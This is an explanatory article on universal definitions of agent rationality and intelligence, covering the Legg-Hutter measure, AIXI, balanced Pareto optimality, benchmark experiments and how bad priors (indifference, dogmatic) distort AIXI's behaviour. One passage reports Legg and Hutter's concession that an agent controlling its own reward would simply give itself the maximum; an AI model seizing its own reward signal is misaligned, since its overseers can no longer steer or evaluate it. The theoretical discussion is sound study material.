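# Defining rationality, corrigibility and safety across all environments

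## Agents, environments, and what "in every environment" can mean

Theories of artificial agents define properties such as rationality, safety and corrigibility, which is the disposition to accept shutdown or correction without resisting or seeking it. An agent can have such a property in only one setting. For example, a program may play perfect chess and do nothing else, or a robot may be safe in one particular warehouse. A more ambitious definition requires the property in every setting in some large class, which may include every setting a computer could simulate. Researchers have proposed such universal definitions for intelligence, optimal behaviour, corrigibility and safety.

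Requiring a property in every environment is appealing because a program can pass one test by storing the answers, and adding more tests makes this harder. For some definitions, the universal requirement leaves only the agents that really have the property, but for others, every agent satisfies it or none does.

### The agent and its environment

The standard framework comes from reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn from reward. At each step, the agent picks an action, and the environment returns an observation and a reward, a number between 0 and 1. The *history* is the record of all actions, observations and rewards so far. A *policy* is a rule that gives the agent's next action for every possible history. An *environment* is a rule that gives the next observation and reward for every history and action. Both rules may involve chance.

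Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, illustrate this with a coin game. Two 50-cent coins are tossed, and before they settle the player guesses whether 0, 1 or 2 heads will show. A correct guess wins both coins. The guess is the action, the fallen coins are the observation and the dollar is the reward. With fair coins, one head shows half the time and two heads a quarter of the time, so the best policy is to guess 1 in every round. If the coins are strongly biased, a policy that counts past heads and adjusts its guess can do better.

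Total reward can grow without limit, so theorists need a convention for weighing later rewards against earlier ones. Legg and Hutter compare an agent that quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 per step with one that explores for 80 steps at an average of 0.2 and then earns 1.0 per step. After 100 steps, the first agent has a total of about 90 and the explorer has 36. The explorer takes the lead only after about 640 steps, so which agent is better depends on how much the distant future counts.

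The usual convention is geometric discounting, which multiplies the reward by a factor γ, somewhere between 0 and 1, for each step of delay. With γ = 0.95, a reward of 0.7 that lies ten steps ahead counts as about 0.42, and one that lies a hundred steps ahead as just over 0.004. The *value* of a policy in an environment is its expected discounted reward on a scale from 0 to 1:

V = expected value of (1 − γ)(r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …)

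The factor 1 − γ scales the discounted sum so that a reward of 1 at every step has value 1. With γ = 0.95, the first step has 5 per cent of the total weight.

All this assumes that the agent is separate from its environment. *Embedded Agency* (2019) surveys the problems that arise because a real agent is part of the environment it acts on, is smaller than that environment, and consists of parts that can change. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, acknowledges that the assumption is accurate for a program that plays chess or video games but often false for a machine in the physical world. The definitions here therefore describe an idealised agent, whose policy nothing in the environment can rewrite.

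### Environment classes and program length

The *environment class* is the set of environments over which a definition quantifies. A narrow class might contain only multi-armed bandits, where the reward depends only on the latest action, as with a row of slot machines whose odds never change. Legg and Hutter wanted the class to be as large as possible and chose the computable environments, those whose probabilities a computer program can calculate. A fair coin qualifies because the program only has to produce the probability of one half, not the sequence of tosses. Without this restriction, the class would include environments that have no finite description, and nobody could test an agent in those on a computer.

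There are infinitely many computable environments, so a definition that averages over them cannot give them all the same weight. Theorists usually give more weight to simple environments and measure simplicity by program length. A Turing machine is a mathematical model of a computer, with a finite set of instructions and unlimited memory. A universal Turing machine can imitate any other Turing machine, given a suitable program. The *Kolmogorov complexity* of an object is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it on a chosen universal machine, called the *reference machine*.

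The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that prints it. Similarly, the complexity of an environment is the length of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short loop prints it, but a string of a trillion random bits almost certainly has no program much shorter than itself. Changing the reference machine changes these lengths by at most a bounded number of bits, because a translator program of fixed length lets one machine run the other's programs.

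### The order of the quantifiers

"Success in every environment" has a weak reading and a strong one. With π for a policy and ν for an environment, they are:

- weak: for every ν there is some π that succeeds in ν
- strong: there is one π that succeeds in every ν

On the weak reading, each environment has some policy that succeeds in it. This is true of any class that excludes environments where every policy fails. It places no requirement on any single agent, because the policy can differ between environments and can be chosen by someone who already knows the environment. The strong reading does not follow from the weak one, because it requires a single policy, fixed before anyone knows which environment it will face, to succeed in all of them.

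The literature on general agents uses the strong reading. *On the Possibility of Learning in Reactive Environments with Arbitrary Dependence* (2008) describes the objective as a single policy with high value in many environments simultaneously. The formal condition in *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures* puts the existence of a policy before "for all environments", so the same policy must work in all of them. Choosing the best policy for each known environment does not meet this condition, because the policy changes with the environment.

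Leike states the general problem as choosing a policy that maximises expected reward in any environment of a class, and he remarks that the statement is "kept vague on purpose". Even on the strong reading, it does not settle how much reward in one environment makes up for a loss in another.

### Two doors and a single choice

Two environments show why that matters. In each, the agent makes a single, final choice between a left door and a right door. In the *left-pays* environment, the left door gives reward 1 forever and the right door gives 0 forever. In the *right-pays* environment, the rewards are swapped. Nothing before the choice reveals which environment the agent is in. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* contains this example under the name HeavenHell.

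The table compares three policies by several criteria. The average weights the left-pays environment at 70 per cent and the right-pays environment at 30 per cent. The worst case is the lower of a policy's two values. A policy's *regret* in an environment is the best value achievable there minus the value the policy gets, and the table lists the larger of its two regrets. One policy dominates another if it does at least as well in both environments and better in at least one.

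| Policy | Value, left-pays | Value, right-pays | 70/30 average | Worst case | Largest regret | Does another policy dominate it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always left | 1 | 0 | 0.7 | 0 | 1 | No |
| Always right | 0 | 1 | 0.3 | 0 | 1 | No |
| Coin flip | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | No |

The "always left" policy is perfect if judged only by the left-pays environment, and it also has the best 70/30 average. The coin flip has the best worst case and the lowest maximum regret. Dominance does not rank any policy above another.

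A policy that picks left with probability p has value p in the environment that rewards left and 1 − p in the one that rewards right. These values add up to 1, so raising one lowers the other by the same amount. This means no policy dominates another, and no policy has a worst-case value above 0.5. The coin flip reaches that limit, but half the time it never receives any reward.

Leike uses the same example and counts regret as an undiscounted sum. After m steps, the policy that always chooses left has lost m units of reward in the environment that rewards right and nothing in the one that rewards left, and the reverse holds for the policy that always chooses right. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (2019) gives the general result that, even for a finite class of environments, no algorithm can guarantee regret that grows more slowly than time unless one makes further assumptions. This is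 because an environment may contain a *trap*, a situation, like the one behind the wrong door, that the agent can enter but not leave and in which it permanently loses the reward it could have had.

So the weak reading holds for these two environments, because left works in one and right in the other, but the strong reading fails. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* states, "No single agent can perform well in both environments."

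### Two doors, with further tries

If the agent can choose again at every step, a wrong choice loses only that step's reward. The paying door gives 1 for that step and the other door gives 0. A policy called *try and keep* opens the left door first, stays with a door as long as it gives 1, and switches after any step that gives 0. In the left-pays environment it never leaves the left door, so its value is 1. In the right-pays environment it gets 0 on the first step and 1 on every later step, so its value is 0.95 when γ = 0.95.

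| Policy | Value, left-pays | Value, right-pays | 70/30 average | Worst case | Largest regret | Does another policy dominate it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always left | 1 | 0 | 0.7 | 0 | 1 | Yes |
| Always right | 0 | 1 | 0.3 | 0 | 1 | Yes |
| Coin flip at each step | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Yes |
| Try and keep | 1 | 0.95 | 0.985 | 0.95 | 0.05 | No |

No plan that ignores the rewards can come close to this. At each step, exactly one of the two environments rewards the door chosen, so the plan's two values still add up to 1. This is true whether the plan follows a fixed schedule of doors or chooses them by coin flips. Try and keep exceeds that total because its second action depends on its first reward. Dominance was useless when the choice was final, but it now eliminates every plan that ignores the rewards. For each of them, either try and keep or its mirror image (which opens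 the right door first) does at least as well in both environments and better in one.

In the left-pays environment, "always left" and "try and keep" behave identically and both have value 1, so that environment alone cannot distinguish them. Only the requirement to do well in the other environment too excludes the hard-coded plan, "always left". It excludes that plan because the agent finds out which environment it is in while it can still act on the information. When the choice was final, the agent got the same information one step too late to use it.

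Try and keep is good in both environments but perfect in only one, and no policy is perfect in both, since any first step is wrong in one of them. The worst-case loss also rises with the size of the class. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* describes a set of environments where exactly one of N possible actions is correct in each. An agent that does not know the correct action can only try them one after another, so for any order there is an environment in which it is wrong N − 1 times before it is right. With two doors, that means one wrong step. With a hundred doors and γ = 0.95, a policy that tries them in a fixed order has a worst-case value of about 0.006.

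Try and keep looked like a learner in the first two environments, but a third two-door environment shows that it is just another fixed rule. Suppose the left door pays on odd steps and the right door on even steps. Try and keep wins the first step on the left, stays there and loses the second, then moves to the right just as the left pays again. It keeps switching one step late, so it loses every step after the first. Its value is 0.05, while the coin flip still gets 0.5.

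### Degenerate solutions and how universal definitions fail

A *degenerate solution* is an agent, policy or reward function that satisfies a definition but lacks what the definition's author wanted to capture. If we define a competent agent as one that reaches value 1 in the left-pays environment, then always left is a degenerate solution. Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, is close to a real example. Legg and Hutter observe that if the rules of chess changed, Kasparov would still be a formidable player, but the machine would be useless without significant human intervention.

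Luck can also produce a degenerate solution. In another of their examples, a questioner lays out twenty $10 notes and asks "Yes or No?" about each in turn. The player receives the note for a Yes and loses it for a No. The player does not know that the questioner will shoot anyone who answers Yes in the thirteenth round. Someone too dim to notice the pattern may answer No then and live. A definition of intelligence based on this game alone could rank that player above one who had noticed it.

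Researchers add environments to a definition to exclude such cases. The resulting universal definition can still fail in three ways, all of which occur in the example of the two doors. Leike reviewed eight candidate definitions of an optimal policy and discarded most of them for one of these reasons.

Every policy, including degenerate ones, may satisfy the definition. Pareto optimality requires that no other policy dominate the chosen one, and every policy meets this condition when the choice of door is final. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved the same for the class of all computable environments.

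A definition may also be impossible for any policy to satisfy. "Achieves the best possible value in each environment" requires a value of 1 in both environments, which no policy achieves, even with further tries. Such a definition excludes degenerate solutions along with every other policy. It can be relaxed by allowing a limited number of early mistakes, or by including only environments from which an agent can recover. Either change makes the definition less universal than it first appeared.

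Finally, the best policy may depend on the weights given to the environments. When the choice of door is final, always choosing left is best if the environment that rewards left has 70% of the weight, and always choosing right is best if it has 30%. At 50/50, every policy scores 0.5. The usual weighting scheme halves an environment's weight for every extra bit in its shortest program. These weights depend on the reference machine, because the two environments differ only in which door has which label, and the machine determines which environment has the shorter program. If the program for the environment that rewards left is one bit shorter, that environment gets twice the weight of the other and always choosing left is best, while on a machine that makes the other program one bit shorter, always choosing right is best.

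## The universal intelligence measure: averaging over all computable environments

The universal intelligence measure, which Legg and Hutter proposed in 2007, scores each policy by its average value over all computable environments, with more weight on the simpler ones. Because the score is an average, a policy can score well without succeeding in every environment, and some policy always has the highest score. The definition can therefore always be satisfied. The measure could still give a high score to an agent that merely repeats stored behaviour.

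### From ten definitions to one formula

Legg and Hutter began with ten definitions of human intelligence, most of them by psychologists. Dearborn called it the capacity "to learn or to profit by experience", Wechsler included the ability to "deal effectively with the environment", and Sternberg described it as skill in achieving whatever one wants from life. In all of these, an individual interacts with something outside itself, pursues a goal, and cannot know in advance everything it will meet. Legg and Hutter condensed these shared features into "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They deliberately left out reasoning, planning and memory, because an agent that lacks a useful ability will do worse in some environments anyway.

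The formal version is:

Υ(π) = sum over all environments μ in E of 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here Υ (upsilon) is the universal intelligence of policy π, E is the class of computable environments, K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of environment μ, and V(π, μ) is the value of π in μ. The factor 2^(−K(μ)) is the usual weighting by program length.

The formula represents goals as reward, which lets the environment set the task and leaves the agent to find out what earns reward. An agent with a single built-in goal could only be tested on that goal, and explaining a new one in words would require an agent that understands language. Animal trainers have the same problem and solve it by using food as a reward.

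Restricting the measure to computable environments makes testing by computer possible, but it might exclude the real world. Legg and Hutter reply that no known law of physics is uncomputable, including the laws of quantum theory and those governing chaotic systems. They argue that even if physicists did find such a law, computable approximations would still be accurate in a huge range of situations.

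Reward must be bounded, or one environment with unlimited reward could dominate the sum. Geometric discounting would bound it, but it also limits how far ahead the agent looks. With γ = 0.95, the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), is about 20 steps. Whatever the horizon, some task needs a longer one. Chess, for example, requires looking further ahead than the five steps that are enough for tic-tac-toe. Legg and Hutter therefore dropped the discount factor and admitted only environments whose total reward never exceeds 1. Leike and Hutter instead use explicit discounting, which also keeps every value between 0 and 1.

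The extra weight on simple environments comes from Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Most people continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. The polynomial 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 fits the same four numbers but gives 58 as the fifth, which is marked wrong on an intelligence test. Because environments with longer programs get less weight, agents that prefer simple explanations do better on average.

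The weights depend on the reference machine, and Hibbard (2008) showed in *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence* that the measure is biased unless one restricts the choice of machine. The standard no-free-lunch theorems, under which every policy scores the same, do not apply because the weights are unequal.

### A sum over three environments

Suppose the class contains only three two-door environments, in which the agent chooses again at every step: left-pays, right-pays and the alternating one, where the left door gives the reward first. Suppose also that their shortest programs are 1, 2 and 3 bits long. Real programs would be much longer, but these lengths give convenient weights of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8.

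The table uses γ = 0.95. The "alternate" policy opens the left and right doors in turn, whatever happens. The "identify" policy opens the left door first. If that gives no reward, the right door must always give one, so the policy opens the right door from then on. If the left door does give a reward, the policy opens it again, and the second reward distinguishes the two remaining environments.

| Policy | Left-pays (1/2) | Right-pays (1/4) | Alternating (1/8) | Weighted sum |
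|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always left | 1 | 0 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| Alternate | 0.51 | 0.49 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Coin flip | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.44 |
| Try and keep | 1 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.74 |
| Identify | 1 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.86 |

The weights add up to 0.875, so no policy can score more than that. "Identify" comes close, and both hard-coded plans score much lower. "Try and keep" gets almost nothing in the alternating environment but still scores 0.74, because that environment has little weight. If its shortest program had 10 bits instead of 3, the failure would lower the score by less than 0.001.

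Over the full class of computable environments, a policy can also fail in every environment with a very long program and still have a high score. The weights of all environments sum to at most 1, so the environments with very long programs have very little total weight, even though there are infinitely many of them.

Insa-Cabrera, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues (2012), in *The ANYNT Project Intelligence Test Λone*, object to this weighting by complexity. They doubt that an agent that solves every problem below 20 bits and none above is more intelligent than one that does reasonably well at all of them. They also note that many short programs are useless as tests, such as one that returns the same observation and reward forever. Legg and Hutter accept that complexity and difficulty differ, since an environment with an intricate structure is easy if it gives full reward for any action. They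 still weight by complexity because Occam's razor applies to hypotheses about the whole environment, including the parts that do not affect reward.

Nobody can calculate the sum for the full class, but Legg and Hutter argue informally that it ranks simple agents sensibly. Deep Blue scores very low because chess is one fairly complex environment among infinitely many. A basic learner that records the average reward after each observation-action pair scores higher, since many environments have regularities it can use. It fails in environments where the reward depends on changing the previous action, but a learner with a longer memory succeeds.

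Both learners do badly in an environment modelled on a playground slide. Resting at the bottom earns a small reward and climbing earns nothing. Sliding down earns sixteen times what resting would earn at the same step, so an agent that plans two steps ahead climbs.

### AIXI and balanced Pareto optimality

AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter defined before the measure existed, is the policy with the highest universal intelligence. It starts with the weight 2^(−K(μ)) for each environment. At every step, it multiplies this initial weight by the probability that the environment would have produced the observations and rewards so far, given the agent's actions. Environments that contradict the history get zero weight. AIXI then considers all possible continuations and takes the action with the highest expected reward under the updated weights, assuming it will choose its later actions in the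 same way.

In the example with three environments, AIXI would follow the "identify" policy. It opens the left door first because that door initially gives a reward in environments with a total weight of 5/8, against 2/8 for the right door. A reward of 1 then rules out right-pays. Left-pays still has four times the weight of the alternating environment, so the left door is again the better choice.

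AIXI maximises the measure almost by definition. Leike and Hutter combine all the environments into a single weighted mixture, which behaves as though one of them had been picked at random at the start, with probability equal to its weight. A policy's value in the mixture is the weighted sum of its values in the separate environments, which is its universal intelligence. AIXI is defined as a policy that is optimal in the mixture, so there can be more than one AIXI if several policies tie.

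Having the highest score is called *balanced Pareto optimality*, a name that reflects how the average handles trade-offs. An agent that switches from AIXI's policy to another may score higher in some environments and lower in others, but the weighted losses are always at least as large as the weighted gains. In the three-environment case, switching from "identify" to "alternate" gains 0.05 in the alternating environment and loses almost 0.5 in each of the other two. After weighting, the gain is 0.006 and the loss is 0.36.

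A balanced Pareto optimal policy is also Pareto optimal in the ordinary sense. Every environment has positive weight, so a policy that did at least as well in every environment and better in at least one would have a higher weighted sum. However, a Pareto optimal policy need not be balanced Pareto optimal. "Alternate" is the only one of the five policies with a perfect value in the alternating environment, so none of the others dominates it, but its average is poor.

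No agent scores 0 or 1 on the full class, because the class contains one environment where the reward is always 1 and another where it is always 0, whatever the agent does. Leike and Hutter add that the lowest possible score is as hard to achieve as the highest, because an agent that reliably avoids reward needs to understand its environment just as well as one that seeks it.

### A table that scores almost as well as AIXI

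Leike and Hutter proved that some hard-coded policies score arbitrarily close to the maximum over the full class of environments, although the three-environment case suggests that averaging penalises hard-coded behaviour. Their policy uses a table of AIXI's first k actions for every history that could arise in that time, then repeats one arbitrary action forever. This policy is computable even though AIXI is not, because a program can contain any finite table. A large enough k brings the policy's score within any chosen margin of AIXI's.

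The proof depends on discounting. Two policies that agree for the first k steps earn the same expected reward during those steps. Each later reward lies between 0 and 1, so their values differ by at most the share of the discount weight that falls after step k. With geometric discounting, that share is γ^k, which for γ = 0.95 is just under 0.01 after 90 steps and below 0.001 after 135.

This bound holds in each environment separately, so adding environments or changing their weights cannot expose the table. A discount factor closer to 1 can. With γ = 0.999, 91 per cent of the weight falls after the 90th step, when the agent has stopped responding to anything. But extending the table to about 4,600 steps reduces that share to 1 per cent, and for any fixed discount factor some table is long enough to do the same. Legg and Hutter's original version, which has no discount factor, has the same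 weakness, because if total reward cannot exceed 1, the reward that AIXI can expect after step k shrinks towards zero as k grows.

Whether the table is a degenerate solution depends on what one wants from the definition. The philosopher Ned Block described a machine that passes for a human in conversation, and so passes the Turing test, by looking up every reply in a gigantic table. He argued that it would have no intelligence. Legg and Hutter reply that they "simply do not care" whether an agent uses a clever algorithm or an absurdly large table, as long as it solves a huge range of problems.

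That reply is reasonable for a table that covers everything the agent will ever meet. It is weaker for a table that ends at step 90, because after that the agent might open the left door forever in a world where only the right door gives reward. Up to step 90, though, the table adapts as well as AIXI does, because its entries, unlike a fixed sequence of actions, depend on what the agent has seen.

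Nobody could build the table in practice. Even with only two possible outcomes per step, a 90-step table would need more than 10^27 entries. The theorem also gives no way to fill them in, and a general method for doing so would make AIXI computable.

### Testing agents on random programs

In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) turned the definition into a working test. They generated random programs in BF, a programming language with eight symbols, and ran each program as an environment. Longer programs come up less often in random sampling, so the sampling weights the environments without anyone having to calculate Kolmogorov complexity. An agent's score is its average reward over the sample.

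Legg and Veness departed from the theory in several ways for practical reasons. They discarded any program that needed more than 1,000 computation steps to respond, since no method can always tell whether a program will finish. About 90 per cent stayed within the limit. They also dropped discounting, because it gives the least weight to the late steps, when an agent has learned the most. Rewards ran from −100 to +100, and one bit in each program decided whether to reverse their sign, so an agent that acts at random scores zero.

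They compared six agents, using 10,000 sampled programs for all but the slowest:

- Random chooses every action by chance.
- Freq tracks the average reward of each action and ignores observations.
- Q(0), Q(λ) and HLQ(λ) are versions of Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the long-run reward of each action in each situation and updates the estimates after every step.
- MC-AIXI is a computable approximation to AIXI that samples possible futures. It was the slowest of the six.

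In runs of 100,000 steps, the scores rose in that order, with MC-AIXI at the top. In shorter runs MC-AIXI lost its lead, apparently because its more complex model of the environment takes longer to learn, while the others kept their order. More planning effort consistently raised MC-AIXI's score. Increasing its memory depth stopped helping at about eight, although the error bars were too wide to be certain of this.

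The ranking stayed the same when Legg and Veness changed the number of symbols on the machine's tape from 5 to 2, 10 or 20. These are small changes to one simple language, and Legg and Veness count the result as a single data point. They also judged the test by whether it ranked agents as experts would expect. This check shows that the measure gives sensible results, but it could not reveal a case where the experts are wrong.

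Almost 40 per cent of the sampled programs had 10 symbols or fewer, and those with fewer than five were not very interesting. Once programs reached 30 symbols, many of the environments seemed incomprehensible to the authors. To get more information from each run, they sampled programs of 20 to 40 symbols more heavily and corrected the average to compensate. Because the environments were drawn afresh from such a large set, a designer could not cheat by storing answers, but could still tune an agent to the kinds of pattern that short BF programs produce.

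### Humans against Q-learning

The ANYNT project set out to build a test that humans, animals and machines could all take. Its environments are networks of cells in which two objects, Good and Evil, move in a repeating pattern. An agent gains reward by landing on Good's cell and loses it by landing on Evil's. The project used these environments instead of sampling arbitrary programs because many arbitrary programs ignore what the agent does. The designers balanced the environments so that random behaviour earns zero on average. They also removed traps by making sure that the agent's actions always continue to affect its reward.

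Insa Cabrera (2011), in *Analysis of first prototype universal intelligence tests*, first tested Q-learning without humans. After 10,000 steps in one environment with eight cells, random moves averaged a reward of about 0 per step, and a fixed rule that follows Good when it is within reach averaged just under 0.5. Q-learning reached about 0.63, but needed thousands of steps to overtake the fixed rule. An "oracle" that could see the objects' next moves reached 0.83. Over 300 random environments, Q-learning's results fell as complexity rose, while those of the other three strategies hardly changed.

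For the comparison with humans, each test had seven environments with between three and nine cells. The agent had 20 steps in the smallest environment and 80 in the largest, for a total of 350, which takes a person about 20 minutes. Humans and Q-learning were tested separately in the same environments. The screen for humans used neutral symbols and did not show the total reward so far, in case this affected their motivation. Insa Cabrera had chosen Q-learning's settings beforehand from 400 combinations, each tried in 1,000 sessions.

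The humans did no better than Q-learning. Insa-Cabrera and colleagues concluded that the test misses some components of intelligence, and suggested several causes. The environments were small enough for Q-learning to keep a record of every situation. Each exercise was independent, so people could not apply what they had learned in one to the next. Good and Evil did not react to the player, and there was no noise. Legg and Veness also suspected that the environments were the cause, because their simple random patterns suit algorithms better than people.

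The measure might also rank humans lower than expected. Legg and Hutter raised this possibility in 2007, because much of the human brain is specialised for information from the human senses. If so, a low human score would correctly reflect general ability. The ANYNT experiment does not show which explanation is right, because it used a narrow class of environments rather than a sample of all computable ones. It does show that researchers tend to blame the test when its ranking contradicts their intuition, so they still judge intelligence partly by a standard outside the formula.

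### Objections to the definition

Nobody can calculate an agent's exact score, because no program can compute the Kolmogorov complexity of every environment. Legg and Hutter reply that a definition and a test have different purposes, and they compare intelligence with randomness. If mathematicians defined a random sequence as one that passes a particular set of statistical tests, someone could construct a regular sequence that passes them all. A better definition rules out every regularity, even though nobody can check for all of them. Similarly, someone could build an agent to pass a finite intelligence test, but it may do badly in other environments, which the uncomputable definition also counts.

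Levin's Kt complexity is a computable substitute. It adds the logarithm of a program's running time to its length, which makes it possible to find the shortest suitable program. The search can still take a lot of computation. Legg and Veness report that establishing the complexity of a 15-symbol program for the C-test, an earlier test, required running more than two trillion programs.

Legg and Hutter also concede that the framework would be meaningless if the agent fully controlled its own reward, because the perfect agent would give itself the maximum. They compare this to a person taking drugs. They say a more accurate model would have a separate goal system that observes the environment and issues the reward. For simplicity, they made this system part of the environment, so the agent cannot control it unless the environment's rules allow it to.

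*Modifying Universal Intelligence Measure*, a forum post, proposes restating both AIXI and the measure with utility functions. A utility function assigns a number directly to a whole history, without a step-by-step reward signal. Discounted reward is a special case, so the change would cover more goals. It would not by itself exclude the table that copies AIXI, because a table of k steps can still come close to the best score if events after step k make little difference to the utility.

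The last objection is that the definition places the agent outside its environment. Legg and Hutter answer eight common criticisms, but not this one. In their framework, the environment waits for each action however long the agent takes to compute it, so an agent that needs a year to choose a move gets the same score as one that makes the same choice at once. The world changes while a real agent thinks.

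Their remarks on efficiency give a partial answer. They argue that if limited computing power is a fact of nature, every real agent already faces it and the definition need not mention it. If nature sets no such limit, it would be strange to deny that an enormously powerful machine is intelligent. And no one would call a rat with human-level abilities more intelligent than a human because its brain is smaller. This is a good reason to leave brain size out of the definition, but not decision time, because an agent that is part of the world can lose reward by deciding slowly.

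AIXI is the clearest example of the separation between agent and environment. AIXI is uncomputable but considers only computable environments, so none of them can contain AIXI. It can be uncertain about everything outside itself, but it has no hypothesis in which its own computation takes place within the environment.

The class includes some kinds of damage, since an environment can ignore the agent's actions after a certain step or scramble its observations. In Leike and Hutter's version, it can also stop producing observations, which one may interpret as the agent's death, although they treat this mainly as a technical device. But the agent's policy stays intact in all these cases.

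## How the choice of reference machine changes the ranking

The weights in the universal intelligence measure depend on the reference machine. Prediction methods based on program length are fairly robust to a change of machine, but agents that act are not. Leike and Hutter proved that a policy of doing nothing scores almost as high as any policy can under one machine, and that AIXI scores close to zero under another.

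### Why predictors survive a change of machine

By the *invariance theorem*, changing the universal machine changes the Kolmogorov complexity of any string by at most a constant, which depends on the length of the translator programs. If the shortest program for a sequence is 50 bits long on one machine and the translator is 200 bits long, then the other machine has a program of at most 250 bits for that sequence, even if the sequence is a trillion digits long.

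This carries over to Solomonoff induction, a prediction method introduced by Ray Solomonoff in 1964, which AIXI extends to acting. The method predicts the next bit of a sequence with a mixture of all programs that gives shorter programs more weight. Each new bit eliminates the programs that predicted something else. If some program generates the sequence, the number of wrong predictions is at most a fixed multiple of the length of the shortest such program. Changing the machine therefore raises this limit only by a constant. In the example, the limit goes from a multiple of 50 to the same multiple of 250, which matters little over a million bits.

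The constant can still be enormous. In *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, Müller takes a string s of a million coin tosses. A natural machine running a random program prints s with probability about 2^(−1,000,000), since s almost certainly has no short program. A second machine prints s if its input is a single 0, and if the first bit is 1, it runs the rest of its input on the natural machine. This second machine is also universal, but it prints s with probability more than one half.

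The philosopher Tom Sterkenburg (2026) explains in *Solomonoff induction* that this is consistent with the theorem because the order of choices matters. For two fixed machines, the complexities per bit converge as sequences get longer, but once a sequence is fixed, one can pick two machines whose complexities for it differ by any amount. The effect on the weights is larger still, because they depend exponentially on program length. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) calculates that if two machines never disagree by more than c bits, the weights they give to the same data source can differ by a factor of up to 4^c, which is about a million when c is ten.

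### What an agent never tries, it never learns

A predictor sees the next bit whether or not its prediction was right, so it corrects bad initial weights, but an agent sees only what follows from the action it took. If the agent believes that the right door leads to disaster, it will keep opening the left one, and what it finds there may never contradict that belief.

As AIXI follows its policy, its estimate of what that policy will earn still converges to the truth, but its estimates for actions it does not take can stay wrong forever.

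The guarantee for prediction requires only that every program start with some positive weight. Sterkenburg argues that this property makes Solomonoff induction reliable, and that it is unclear what the preference for simplicity adds. Positive weight is not enough for an agent. The hypothesis that the right door gives a high reward may start with a small positive weight, but that weight grows only if the agent sees evidence for it, which may require opening the right door.

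Leike and Hutter used this weakness to construct two priors under which AIXI misbehaves, each by modifying an ordinary universal machine. Both priors still give every computable environment positive weight, so they satisfy the definition of a universal prior.

### The indifference prior

The first construction applies to an agent with a lifetime of m steps, which does not care what happens afterwards. Suppose there are two actions, 0 and 1. The altered machine reads the first m bits of any program as a mask and the rest as an ordinary program. At each step, it passes the agent's action to the ordinary program unchanged if the corresponding mask bit is 0, or flipped if the bit is 1.

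Every ordinary program now appears in 2^m versions, one for each mask, all with the same length and so the same weight. At each step, half of this weight belongs to masks that reverse the action, so the ordinary program in effect receives a fair coin flip whatever the agent does. The agent cannot learn to predict the reversals, because each bit of the mask applies to only one step and gives no information about the next. The expected reward is therefore the same for all policies, and AIXI's behaviour depends entirely on how it breaks ties.

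Suppose an agent makes a single, final choice between two doors, and the ordinary machine gives 70 per cent of the weight to the environment where the left door pays and 30 per cent to the one where the right door pays. Mask 0 leaves these weights unchanged and mask 1 swaps them. Averaging over the two masks gives each environment equal weight, so every policy scores 0.5.

The construction produces an exact tie only if the mask is as long as the agent's life. If the lifetime grows while the machine stays the same, the tie breaks once the mask runs out. Geometric discounting does not produce an exact tie, because later steps always keep some weight, but with γ = 0.95 a mask of 90 bits brings the scores of all policies to within 0.01 of one another.

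Leike and Hutter call this machine unnatural because its shortest program has more than m bits. They add that prediction has a similar problem. If the shortest program for a sequence has more than m bits, the guarantee for Solomonoff induction does not rule out getting all of the first m predictions wrong.

### The dogmatic prior

The second construction makes AIXI follow any computable policy one likes, and it needs no finite lifetime. It has three ingredients:

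- an ordinary universal mixture of all computable environments
- a chosen policy, such as always opening the left door
- a punishing environment, which behaves exactly like the ordinary mixture as long as the agent follows the chosen policy, and pays 0 forever from the first departure onwards

The new prior gives the punishing environment a weight of 1/2 and the ordinary mixture a weight of ε/2, where ε is a small positive number. If ε = 0.01, the weights are 0.5 and 0.005, so the punishing environment has about 99 per cent of the total weight and the ordinary mixture has about 1 per cent.

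These shares do not change while the agent follows the chosen policy, because both components assign the same probability to everything the agent sees. After a thousand steps, the agent still assigns 99 per cent probability to the punishing environment.

Suppose the agent now considers a different action. In the punishing environment, this is worth 0. In the ordinary mixture, it is worth at most 1, because no value exceeds 1. The expected value of departing is therefore at most

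0.9901 × 0 + 0.0099 × 1 = 0.0099

If the agent stays with the chosen policy, its expected reward under both components is the same as under the ordinary mixture. Staying is strictly better whenever this reward is more than 0.01, so the agent departs only when it expects the policy to earn almost nothing.

Suppose the left door actually gives a reward of 0.2 at every step and the right door gives 1. AIXI with the dogmatic prior for "always left" learns that the left door gives 0.2. This is well above 0.01, so the agent never opens the right door. If it did so once, it would receive a reward of 1, which the punishing environment rules out, and the 99 per cent weight on that environment would drop to zero.

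Leike and Hutter show that the problem extends to very simple tasks. In a prediction task with a reward of 1 for each correct bit, AIXI with the dogmatic prior for a policy that gets every third bit right earns an average of 1/3, while random guessing earns 1/2. In a multi-armed bandit, AIXI can get stuck on any arm with a positive average reward, even the worst. The same construction works for Bayesian agents in general if their priors can be reweighted freely.

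Leike later added a third bad choice, the Gödel prior. It stops AIXItl, a version of AIXI with limits on computing time and program length, from taking any action.

### What happens to the intelligence scores

The dogmatic prior can make AIXI imitate any computable policy almost perfectly. With γ = 0.95 again, AIXI only has to match the policy's actions for 90 steps to match its value to within 0.01 in every environment. Only finitely many histories can occur in that time, and after each of them the policy has a positive expected value under the ordinary mixture. If ε is set below the smallest of these values, AIXI will follow the policy for all 90 steps. If the agent has a finite lifetime, the same method makes any policy, computable or not, the only optimal one for its whole life.

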